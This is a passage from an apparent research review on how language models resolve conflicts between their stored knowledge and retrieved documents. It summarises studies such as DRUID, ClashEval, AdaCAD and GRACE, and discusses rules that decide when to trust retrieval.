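Most of these experiments use a one-sentence claim, so they provide little evidence about coherence. Jin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite their false claims about capitals as longer documents. The table shows how often three models kept the stored answer.

| Model | One sentence | Document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 43.1% |
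| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% | 95.5% |

The documents made GPT-2 XL somewhat more likely to accept the false capital, but LLaMA2-7B almost always rejected it. Telling LLaMA2-7B to answer from the document barely increased acceptance. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' finding that their version of Llama2-7B readily accepted generated passages. Rewriting a sentence as a document changes its length, its details and the distance between the claim and the question, any of which could affect copying.

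Lou and colleagues found that a steering direction derived from short false claims also counteracted coherent passages about the same facts. A single change inside the network can thus counteract both kinds of text, but this doesn't show whether coherence strengthens copying, weakens the heads that suppress copying, or acts elsewhere. Researchers could test this by tracing the same heads while changing only how well the details fit the claim.

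## Studies with real documents

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote or edited passages to contradict a model. Real documents are usually longer, often true, and may mention several possible answers or take no clear position. Researchers have used them to check whether models still resist contrary text, and whether the same features predict acceptance as with constructed passages. Real documents give researchers less control, because the popularity of a subject, the quality of the writing and the truth of the claims tend to vary together.

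### True documents against wrong answers

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* tests the situation retrieval-augmented generation is meant for, where the model is wrong and the document is right. In one example, the model's stored answer is that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but a biographical passage gives the illness as cholera. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and four open models from the Llama2 and Mistral families on six public question sets, in which every question comes with a document containing the answer.

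Each model first answered the questions without the document. A program that recognises different wordings of the same answer removed the correct answers, and another removed answers that the document didn't contradict. The model then answered the remaining questions with the document. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5.

| Question set | Questions left after filtering | Kept its wrong answer | Gave the correct answer | Gave another wrong answer |
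|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 20.9% |
| SearchQA | 10% | 5.4% | 72.2% | 22.4% |
| Natural Questions | 31% | 1.7% | 84.0% | 14.3% |
| HotpotQA | 53% | 1.3% | 87.0% | 11.7% |
| SQuAD | 57% | 0.1% | 95.5% | 4.3% |
| NewsQA | 80% | 0.5% | 77.5% | 22.0% |

The open models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. The researchers contrast this with the much higher rates that Longpre and colleagues found with word-swapped passages. But the prompts told the models to answer from the document, and the researchers chose the wording that gave the highest accuracy on each question set. The stored answers in these cases were also all wrong, so many may have been guesses. The low rates show that models can use a true correction when told to, but they don't show how models would treat a false document that contradicts something they know well.

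GPT-3.5 kept its wrong answers most often on TriviaQA and SearchQA, the two sets on which it already answered most questions correctly. Perhaps it is less likely to change an answer, even a wrong one, on familiar subjects. But the filter may also have missed some correct answers, which the model would have been right to keep. These would make up a larger share of the answers counted as wrong on sets where the model had answered most questions correctly. When the researchers skipped the filter and required an exact match in wording, a model with 7 billion parameters appeared to keep 2.1% to 9.2% of its wrong answers, instead of 0.1% to 3.3%.

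Some of the other answers scored as wrong weren't errors either. The researchers read about 100 of them from Mixtral-8x7B on Natural Questions. Of these, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were correct. In 12 the model had misread a table, and in 13 it had picked out something else from the document.

### Documents that also mention the wrong answer

When asked who the main performer was at "this year's halftime show", the model answered Beyoncé. It kept that answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headliner of the Super Bowl 50 show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. All five models kept wrong answers more often when those answers also appeared in the document. Depending on the question set, the difference was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama2-7B and 2.4 to 21.4 for GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that Llama2-7B kept about 9.4% of its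 wrong answers when the document mentioned them and 0.6% when it didn't.

The paper's significance test is flawed because it uses the probability of the exact result observed instead of the probability of a result at least that extreme. But with nearly 7,000 questions, a gap as large as the one on Natural Questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call the effect parametric bias and suggest it could explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues reported in constructed mixtures.

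A document that mentions two plausible answers may simply be harder to read, so the researchers also edited the documents. When they blanked out the first part of the wrong answer, Llama2-7B kept that answer less often, by up to 1.5 points, but its share of correct answers hardly changed. The model seems to have replaced one wrong answer with another. When they added the stored answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in an average of 9.5% of cases, up from 1.6%.

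These edits show that the mention itself affects the model's answer, but they don't show that its agreement with the model's memory has an effect. A model told to extract an answer from the text might also pick a different wrong name placed in the same spot, and the study has no control for this.

The researchers then tried to reduce the effect by adding solved examples to the prompt, two to five for the Llama2 models and eight for the Mistral ones. For Mixtral, correct answers rose from 77.4% to 81.3% on average, and other wrong answers fell from 20.6% to about 15%. But the share of answers in which it kept its wrong stored answer rose from 2.2% to about 3.5%. The researchers' only explanation, offered tentatively, is that too few examples may have fitted into the prompt. We think it more likely that the examples showed the model what an answer should look like, which would fix the many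 formatting errors, but didn't show it how to reject its own answer when the document mentions that answer in passing. Nobody has tested examples chosen for that purpose.

Training Llama2-7B on each question set worked better. On Natural Questions, the extra risk from a mention in the document fell from 8.8 points to 0.9. When the researchers added the wrong answer under "Unrelated text", the model still kept a larger share of its wrong answers, but the average increase was 4.3 points instead of 7.9. A larger model, Llama2-70B, was also less affected by the added text (4.8 points).

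This problem could be common with facts that change, because a page about the current holder of an office usually names earlier ones. The researchers checked this using questions with changing answers from FreshQA, a regularly updated question set. The model's stored answer appeared on the source page for 23% to 34% of the questions, and 44% to 62% of those stored answers were wrong. For Llama2-7B, about one question in five had a source page containing the model's wrong answer. This may partly explain why *DYNAMICQA* found changeable facts harder to correct.

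### Passages from web searches

In the question sets above, the document always contains the answer, which a search engine can't guarantee. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built from ordinary search results. Its 1,329 claims come mostly from fact-checking sites, with some from a dataset of territorial disputes ("Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala"). For each claim, the researchers took the fact-checkers' summary, then searched Google and Bing, split the pages into pieces of up to 200 words, and used a ranking program to pick the most relevant pieces from up to four pages. At least two of the passages had to predate the claim's publication. Two paid annotators judged whether each passage was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

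Of the 5,490 passages, 32% refuted the claim, 17% supported it, and 50% were relevant but inconclusive. About a third of the claims had both supporting and refuting passages. The researchers compared DRUID with CounterFact, a set of one-sentence claims like those Ortu and colleagues used, and with the passages from Xie and colleagues.

| Feature | CounterFact | Xie and colleagues | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
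| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Share of the claim's words found in the passage | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Share of the claim's names found in the passage | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| Passages with hedging words | 0.1% | 15.3% | 36.5% |
| Passages that refer to an outside source | 0% | 27.4% | 40.6% |

Search results were longer, less direct and more cautious than constructed passages. They also shared fewer words with the claim, partly because the researchers removed sentences that almost repeated it when they built DRUID.

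The DRUID researchers also conclude that conflicts with a model's knowledge are less common in real text. Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting passages from Xie and colleagues, and 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID. That last rate is too high to justify calling such conflicts rare in retrieved data, as the researchers do in the paper and Augenstein, a co-author, does again in her keynote summary. Conflicts are less common across DRUID as a whole because half of its passages don't take a clear enough side to contradict anything. Fact-checkers choose claims that people dispute, so the rate could be quite different for everyday searches.

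### How far real passages move a model

Hagström and colleagues measured use of a passage by how it changed the model's probabilities for "True", "False" and "None" (meaning unsure). They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction:

- for a rise, (new − old) / (1 − old)
- for a fall, (new − old) / old

The score adds these changes, counting each as positive if it goes in the direction the passage supports and negative if it goes the other way. One claim from CounterFact is that Airbus produced the Honda SFX, but according to the passage, Honda did. After Llama read the passage, its probability for "False" fell from 64% to 37%, when it should have risen. "None" rose from 16% to 42%, and "True" stayed at 20%. The score is −0.42 − 0.31 + 0 = −0.73.

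The researchers call a negative score "context repulsion". In this case the model became less sure but did not come to believe the false claim. The scale of the scores is unclear because the paper's formula divides the sum by three, but its worked examples don't. This doesn't affect comparisons between datasets.

| Model and prompt | CounterFact | Xie and colleagues | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three solved examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
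| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B, three solved examples | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B, no examples | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The paper's main conclusion is that constructed datasets exaggerate how much models use a passage. The average scores support this when the prompts contain no solved examples, but when they do, Llama scores higher on DRUID than on the constructed datasets. The researchers had tuned those prompts on samples from DRUID, and the averages include its inconclusive passages, which the other datasets lack. In the tuned prompts, Llama also had to judge whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, while Pythia had to judge whether the claim is true based on the evidence. Llama could therefore score well by interpreting the passage correctly, whether or not it would otherwise have judged the claim true.

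In the constructed datasets, both models moved strongly towards supporting passages and often moved away from refuting ones. With DRUID, the scores for supporting passages were lower and the models rarely moved away from a passage. The strong resistance to refuting text in the constructed datasets may therefore come partly from odd sentences or from claims that a model had written itself.

### Features that still predict use

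On DRUID, no single feature of a passage predicted its use well. Shared wording between claim and passage was the best predictor for supporting passages from Xie and colleagues, but its correlation with use on DRUID was low. References to outside sources mattered little. Llama used long refuting passages less than short ones.

A passage's source predicted its influence better than these features of its text did. Both models followed refuting passages more closely when the passages came from a fact-checking site. Fact-checkers' own summaries and passages published after the claim also had more influence. The researchers suggest that fact-checkers' writing may persuade a model because it combines direct discussion of the claim, assertive language and several arguments, even when no single one of these features would.

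Augenstein repeats most of these findings, but also says that models prioritise passages similar to the query, which fits the constructed passages better than DRUID. She also describes later work in which models often preferred the passage in a conflict when checking claims, but relied more on memory for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer.

These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, and real text makes them hard to interpret. A fact-checking article is more likely to be accurate than an average web page, but it is also more direct and often states a verdict. Famous subjects get more fact-checks and more careful articles, and models have already learned more about them. A model might follow a fact-check because the text is clear, because it gives a verdict, or because the model already assigned the claim a low probability. DRUID doesn't measure how popular a claim's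 subject is, so it can't show whether the popularity effect from the PopQA experiments also occurs with search results.

### Editing real web pages

Researchers can regain some experimental control by changing one thing about a real page. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* does this for contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied pages arguing for each answer. The tests of Llama 2 used 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions. The model read one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and a paragraph's score was the share of these trials in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

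Among unedited paragraphs, reading difficulty and vocabulary variety did not predict which one the model sided with. Similarity in meaning to the question predicted this well in every model except GPT-4, and shared phrases predicted it less well. This only seems to contradict the DRUID results, which are based on shared words rather than similarity of meaning, and on passages considered one at a time rather than against each other.

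The researchers had another model edit the paragraphs that argued for yes. Tying the text to the question helped, while adding scientific references or an objective tone did not. They compared each edit with a control that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which changes neither the argument nor its relevance. One edit that the study counts as increasing relevance adds a sentence that makes the paragraph's position obvious, so it may have worked by stating the answer more plainly rather than by making the text more relevant.

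The models had to use only the text, so the contests show which of two pages a model follows, not when a page overrides the model's stored answer. Some of the paired pages don't contradict each other. In one pair, one page warns diabetics about the sweetener erythritol and the other recommends xylitol. Another pair seems to disagree about coral snakes in Africa because one page covers only the American species. Preferring relevant text is sensible in such cases, since the better page is the one that answers the question as asked. The preference becomes a weakness when someone writes a false page to match the question, which a website owner could do on purpose.

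The models also could not identify what influenced their answers. When they were asked to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5, their ratings had little relation to which paragraphs won.

### Models that search for themselves

In May 2024, a search engine recommended glue in pizza sauce, passing on a page that a person would dismiss. One case can't show how often this happens or what the system would have answered without the page.

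*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts. Searching the web helped all of them, but many errors remained.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
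| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |

To find the cause of each error, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the documents with the answer. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back, along with any necessary document that the search had missed. If the model then failed, they attributed the error to the other pages, since it had answered correctly without them. This was the main cause of failure in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ahead of poor searches. The finding rests on few errors, because the two models missed only 43 and 51 questions, and some of those were mistakes in the answer key.

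One question is who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year. An older page, now out of date, lists two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied with four wins. A newer page lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which is true but answers a narrower question. A model therefore can't find the answer just by relying on the newest page. In two earlier test sets, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so relying on the newest page would have worked. Hu and colleagues found that such test sets make the task look much easier than it is.

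The stored answer alone can't have caused these failures, because the same model answered correctly when it read only the right documents. It could still have contributed, since an outdated page may repeat what the model learned in training and so support the stored answer, much as Beyoncé's name did in the halftime question. The tests don't check whether the wrong answer matched the stored one. The error rates also shouldn't be applied to ordinary searches, because the largest of the three question sources, SealQA, consists of questions that its writers revised until leading models failed them.

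### Reports written from conflicting sources

People also ask models for summaries, in which a model can present both sides. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do so, using 100 of the contested questions from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* For each question, three models each read the conflicting web passages and wrote a three-paragraph report. A program split each report into single claims and checked every claim against every passage. A claim counted as contested if at least one passage supported it and another contradicted it.

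| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge and consider all sides | Given detailed rules for handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims were contested under every prompt. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that models often commit to one side despite contradictory evidence, but the measure can't quite establish that. If a report attributes one finding to one source and the opposite finding to another, the program may split the sentence into two claims and count both as contested, even though the report described the disagreement fairly. The researchers suggest that this may be why the detailed rules, which asked for attribution, sometimes led to worse scores than the simpler request.

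The contested claims usually had more support than opposition. Averaged over all claims, 14% to 19% of the passages that took a side contradicted the claim. This fits the majority effect in constructed mixtures, but the study didn't measure how the models answered before they saw the passages, so it can't separate following the majority from following memory. It also gives every source equal weight.

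In a further test, the researchers told models which of their answers had conflicting evidence and let them answer again. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points in four models. In one case, however, the feedback led a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model had first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It switched because several seemingly authoritative pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

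## Rules that use popularity or confidence to choose an answer

If a fact's popularity or a model's confidence indicates when the model's stored answer is reliable, a rule that uses it to choose between that answer and a document's answer should produce more correct answers. Researchers have built such rules and measured their accuracy. Measuring accuracy is a stricter test than predicting which answer the model will give without a rule, because a model can predictably repeat its stored answer even when that answer is wrong.

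### Fetching documents only for obscure subjects

In the oldest of these rules, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a system fetched a Wikipedia paragraph only if the subject of the question had fewer monthly page views than a threshold. The rule is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned GPT-3 and smaller models.

The rule exists because fetched paragraphs sometimes made answers worse. Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers to the PopQA questions with and without a paragraph from a search program.

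| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without it | 17% | 49% |

GPT-3 answered 41% of the questions correctly when the system always fetched a paragraph and 34% when it never did. A rule that made the better choice for each question would have reached 51%. In the 10% of cases where the fetched paragraph turned a right answer into a wrong one, it contained the correct answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

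The researchers set a separate threshold for each of the 16 relationships, such as director or country, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on questions set aside for tuning. Each threshold therefore marks the point where GPT-3's own knowledge became more accurate than one particular search program, and a better search program would raise it. The best version scored 46.5%, which was 5.3 points above the best method without a threshold. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background passage, so the 51% is not its exact upper limit.

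The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little accuracy, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that the system, at the best threshold, fetched a paragraph almost every time.

Popularity has been less useful on other question sets. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested the popularity rule with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets, and on five of them the rule fetched documents for 84% to 100% of the questions. Another rule fetched documents for nearly every question on four of the sets, and the popularity rule's accuracy on those four was within 0.2 points of that rule's.

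Page views may be part of the problem, since among obscure entities they barely track how often each one appears in training text. Mozafari and colleagues found a possible replacement in the model's own judgement of popularity. They asked an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters which of two entities was more popular, and built a ranking from its choices. The ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with mentions in the training text, slightly higher than the correlation for page views, and it stayed positively correlated among rare entities.

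Popularity still affects how much a current model knows. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24.2% of the facts about the least popular entities and 38.7% of those about the most popular. But the share of its statements that were correct varied only from 74.5% to 79.2%, so an entity's obscurity is only a weak reason to distrust a fact the model gives about it.

### Fetching documents when the model is unsure

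Confidence can differ between two questions about the same subject, so it might identify unreliable answers more precisely than the subject's popularity. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) reports that fetching documents lowered accuracy on questions where the model had little uncertainty, so a rule that fetches only when confidence is low could avoid that loss. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 methods, and according to the summary in *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), simple measures of uncertainty often matched complex systems and were more efficient. On difficult questions, though, a rule may make the same choice every time. Several of the simple measures led the system to fetch documents for every question in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions.

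In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence rule on 500 questions from each of three medical question sets. Qwen2.5-32B first chose an option without documents. If that option's probability led the next best by more than a threshold, the rule kept the answer. Otherwise, the model answered again with five documents. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a larger lead than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that the size of the lead does not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

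| Question set | Correct without documents | Correct with documents | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative where documents made little difference, but it was not useful on the specialist questions, where documents helped most. Even a confidence threshold chosen after seeing the results did no better there than fetching documents every time. This is partly because Qwen's score without documents was 14.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and there is no reason to expect lucky guesses to come with more confidence than unlucky ones.

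That explanation fits newer models less well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% of the specialist questions correctly, but its right answers came with higher stated confidence than its wrong ones only 40.8% of the time. Qwen3.7-Plus did somewhat better, at 61.4%. Kimi-K2.6's ratings were no better than chance even on the licensing exam, so difficulty can't be the only cause. However, these tests used only 200 questions per set and asked the models to rate their own confidence.

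### Comparing the answers with and without the document

A system that has already fetched a document can choose between the model's stored answer and the answer it gives with the document by comparing their average token probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested this in *ClashEval*, a study that altered answers in documents by different amounts. Keeping the stored answer when its probability was higher raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%.

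The raw probabilities are not directly comparable, because they cluster near 100% when the model has a document and are spread almost evenly when it doesn't. An answer with a probability of 80% might be among a model's most confident without a document but among its least confident with one. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared percentiles, which show how each probability ranks among others from the same condition. The table gives the results before and after this version of the correction.

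| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 75.4% | 30.4% → 10.7% | 2.1% → 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% → 70.1% | 31.3% → 11.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.0% → 64.9% | 26.4% → 11.1% | 2.1% → 18.8% |

The gain comes from information in the probabilities. When the researchers instead switched back to GPT-4o's stored answers at random until it wrongly kept 8.5% of them, accuracy was only 57.5%.

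The percentages are shares of all cases in which exactly one of the two sources was right, and each source was right in about half of them. The 8.5% therefore means that GPT-4o rejected about 17% of the documents that would have corrected it, compared with about 4% before. The correction still improved accuracy overall in this dataset because wrong documents were so common. If GPT-4o made each kind of error at the same rate elsewhere, the correction would lower accuracy if the document was right in more than roughly three-quarters of such cases.

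A rule like this may help smaller models more than larger ones. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) compared rules that use confidence with prompts that let the model reason about which source to trust. Llama-3-8B did better with the rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better with the prompts. Noisy confidence estimates limited how well the rules worked.

### Why a fixed rule suits only some settings

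In October 2026, Pham and Tran examined how the value of a rule depends on the share of documents that are right. They built a benchmark, GRACE, in which the question stays the same and only the accompanying facts change. The facts come from Wikidata, and each question has four versions:

- The context contains the correct facts.
- A fact needed for the answer is missing.
- A false fact replaces the correct one.
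- The correct and false facts both appear.

For example, in one context, Melbourne is the capital of Western Australia. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

Suppose that a share f of the contexts are right and the rest are wrong. A fixed rule has one average score on right contexts and another on wrong ones, so its overall score is

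f × score on right contexts + (1 − f) × score on wrong contexts

Each rule's score changes linearly with f. Someone who knew f could pick the best rule for each value and score at least as high as with any single rule.

The table illustrates this with published scores for Qwen3.5-35B. The plain reader gets the question and context in one prompt that lets it use its own knowledge. USC samples several answers and picks the most consistent, Astute RAG combines the context with passages the model writes from memory, and GenRead ignores the context. The last column is for Pham and Tran's own system, which receives the true value of f.

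| Share of right contexts | Plain reader | USC | Astute RAG | GenRead | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | −44 | −4 | −1 | 24 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 16 | 0 | 37 |
| 90% | 57 | 59 | 35 | 1 | 62 |

Astute RAG beats the plain reader by 46 points when 10% of the contexts are right but loses by 22 points when 90% are, so neither method is better in general. The system that was given f beat the best alternative at every share tested, although its lead at 90% was too small to be statistically reliable.

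The argument assumes that only the share changes between settings, while the wrong contexts remain equally hard to recognise. It also doesn't prove that every fixed rule is poor, because a rule that spotted every false context would also have a straight line, and no other rule would beat it at any share. The mathematics shows that knowing the share can't hurt, but measuring how much existing methods lose without it takes an experiment.

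### Why disagreement does not settle the matter

Another approach adjusts the weight of the document according to how much it changes the model's probabilities. It builds on contrastive decoding, which boosts the tokens that the document has made more likely. The adjusted probability of each token is proportional to

p(with document) × [p(with document) / p(without document)]^α

where a larger α gives the document more influence. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and a document raises the contrary one from 10% to 60%. With α = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for the contrary answer and 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.18 for the stored one, so the contrary answer ends up at 95%.

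A fixed α can distort answers when there is no conflict. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) edited passages to agree with Llama3-70B's own answers and found that a fixed α of 1 lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0%. Their method, AdaCAD, sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ. In the example above, α would be about 0.15 and the contrary answer would have a probability of 69%. AdaCAD kept accuracy at 86.4% on the passages that agreed with the model and raised it from 51.6% to 62.8% on word-swapped passages.

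For the word-swapped passages, answers count as correct when they match the document, even though the swapped name is false. The results therefore show that AdaCAD makes models follow documents more closely, but they don't show whether the models follow the right documents.

The divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, so it doesn't show whether the document or the model is right. A right document and a wrong one get the same extra weight if they shift the model's probabilities by the same amount. Pham and Tran checked this with Llama-3.1-8B on false contexts. The average weight, α, was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more direct test would compare cases where only the context is right with cases where only the model is right.

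They then looked at 267 false contexts on questions that Llama answered correctly by itself.

| Method | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| Fixed α of 1 | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 32.2% | 51.3% | 16.5% |

AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain reader. Almost all of the difference comes from questions that the plain reader declined to answer. When the context was right, AdaCAD scored highest of the methods tested with Llama.

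Pham and Tran attribute the extra errors to amplification, but the prompts also differed. The plain reader's prompt included an instruction to reply "INSUFFICIENT" if neither source supported an answer, while AdaCAD used prompts from Wang and colleagues. The fixed-α method made fewer errors than AdaCAD with those same prompts, even though it amplified the document more strongly (AdaCAD's α can't exceed 0.69). Running ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompts would show how much amplification contributes.

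Disagreement can still be informative if a system considers what the two answers are. In the olanzapine example from *ClashEval*, a dose of 300 mg is more suspicious than one of 30 mg, but a measure that only compares probabilities doesn't account for the size of the dose.

### One decision at two levels of reliability

Pham and Tran conclude that a system needs separate evidence about the model's knowledge and an estimate of how often documents are right in its setting. Their system works in four steps:

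1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the context. It does this six times, and the system counts how often each note appears.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and adds a hedge such as "I believe".
3. The model reads the context and the hedged notes, then states what each source supports and what it concludes.
4. A trained classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts it for the reliability of the documents, and gives the best candidate if its probability exceeds 50%.

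The adjustment follows the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Because the classifier's main training data had 25% right contexts, a setting with a share π of right contexts multiplies the odds of the context's answer by

[π / (1 − π)] ÷ [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose a model has stored one name for a company's chief executive and a document gives another. The classifier assigns a probability of 30% to the document's answer and 60% to the stored one (both figures are invented). If the documents are unchecked web pages and 25% of them are right, the multiplier is 1, so the system gives the stored name. If the same text comes from a well-kept register in which 90% of the documents are right, the multiplier is 9 ÷ 0.33 = 27. This raises the odds of the document's answer from 0.43 to 11.6, a probability of 92%, so the system gives the document's name.

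The adjustment is only partial, because it leaves the stored name at 60% even though the two names can't both be right. An exact calculation would lower it to 8% or less. Pham and Tran acknowledge that the system may therefore keep some stored answers too long when documents are reliable.

Across all four versions of the GRACE questions, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for USC, the best existing method. With Llama, it scored 35.0, followed by the plain reader at 27.5. Most of the advantage came from false contexts, where the Qwen system scored 17.9 and the plain reader scored −63.9. On correct contexts, it scored about 6 points lower than the plain reader.

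The notes contributed more to this result than the reliability estimate did. Removing them lowered the Qwen score by 21.7 points, whereas varying the assumed share of right contexts between 10% and 50% changed it by less than 2 points. Unlike the methods it beat, the system had also learned from other GRACE questions. It took about 5 seconds per question instead of 0.07.

### Unfamiliar documents and missing knowledge

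Pham and Tran fixed their system and hypotheses in advance, then tested the system on 10,942 cases from *ClashEval*, 89% of them with an altered document. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, far above the plain reader's −53.9 but level with Astute RAG. With Llama, it scored −29.1, while GenRead reached −9.5 by not using the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions. The system's classifier was trained on lists of facts and was badly overconfident about ordinary prose. With Llama, it gave answers an average probability of 49% when only 18% were right.

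They also ran the probability correction from Wu and colleagues on these cases. It scored 6 points above the plain reader with Qwen but 16 points below it with Llama. The prompts may explain part of this, because the plain reader's prompt let the model decline to answer, which this scoring doesn't penalize. Still, the correction's large gains in 2024 evidently don't carry over to every model and prompt.

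The system did worst where the model had little relevant knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60.5% of the time, and the full system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising the assumed reliability of the documents to 99% improved the score to 8.8, as expected, since the system then mostly follows the documents. Pham and Tran advise against using the system for private documents, recent events or statutes. For other settings, they suggest assuming that 25% of unverified documents are right, 50% of mostly reliable ones and at least 90% of curated ones. They don't yet have a method for estimating the share of correct documents from ordinary use, so an operator has to check a sample or guess.

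### Predicting an answer and choosing one

A property that predicts whether a model will accept a contrary premise can be a poor basis for deciding whether it should. The models in *DYNAMICQA* were harder to persuade about facts that change over time, so a rule that copied their behaviour would keep stored answers in the cases where those answers are most likely to be out of date.

Pham and Tran found this problem in questions about who owns or leads an organisation. When the context was right, their Qwen system scored 16.1 points below the plain reader on these questions, because it sometimes gave an outdated name from memory instead. They recommend assuming that documents are more reliable for such facts. The system would then give the document more weight when a fact is changeable, even though the model is more likely to resist the document on those facts.

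Popularity and confidence matter only when the aim is to give a true answer rather than to report what the document states. Even then, they matter only as far as they indicate which source is more likely to be right.

Confidence doesn't catch an error that a model has learned well. One model gave Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser as John Maynard Smith, rather than Nikolaas Tinbergen, in all six sets of notes on the subject. The model also rated the note highly when checking it, so no confidence threshold would have caught the mistake.
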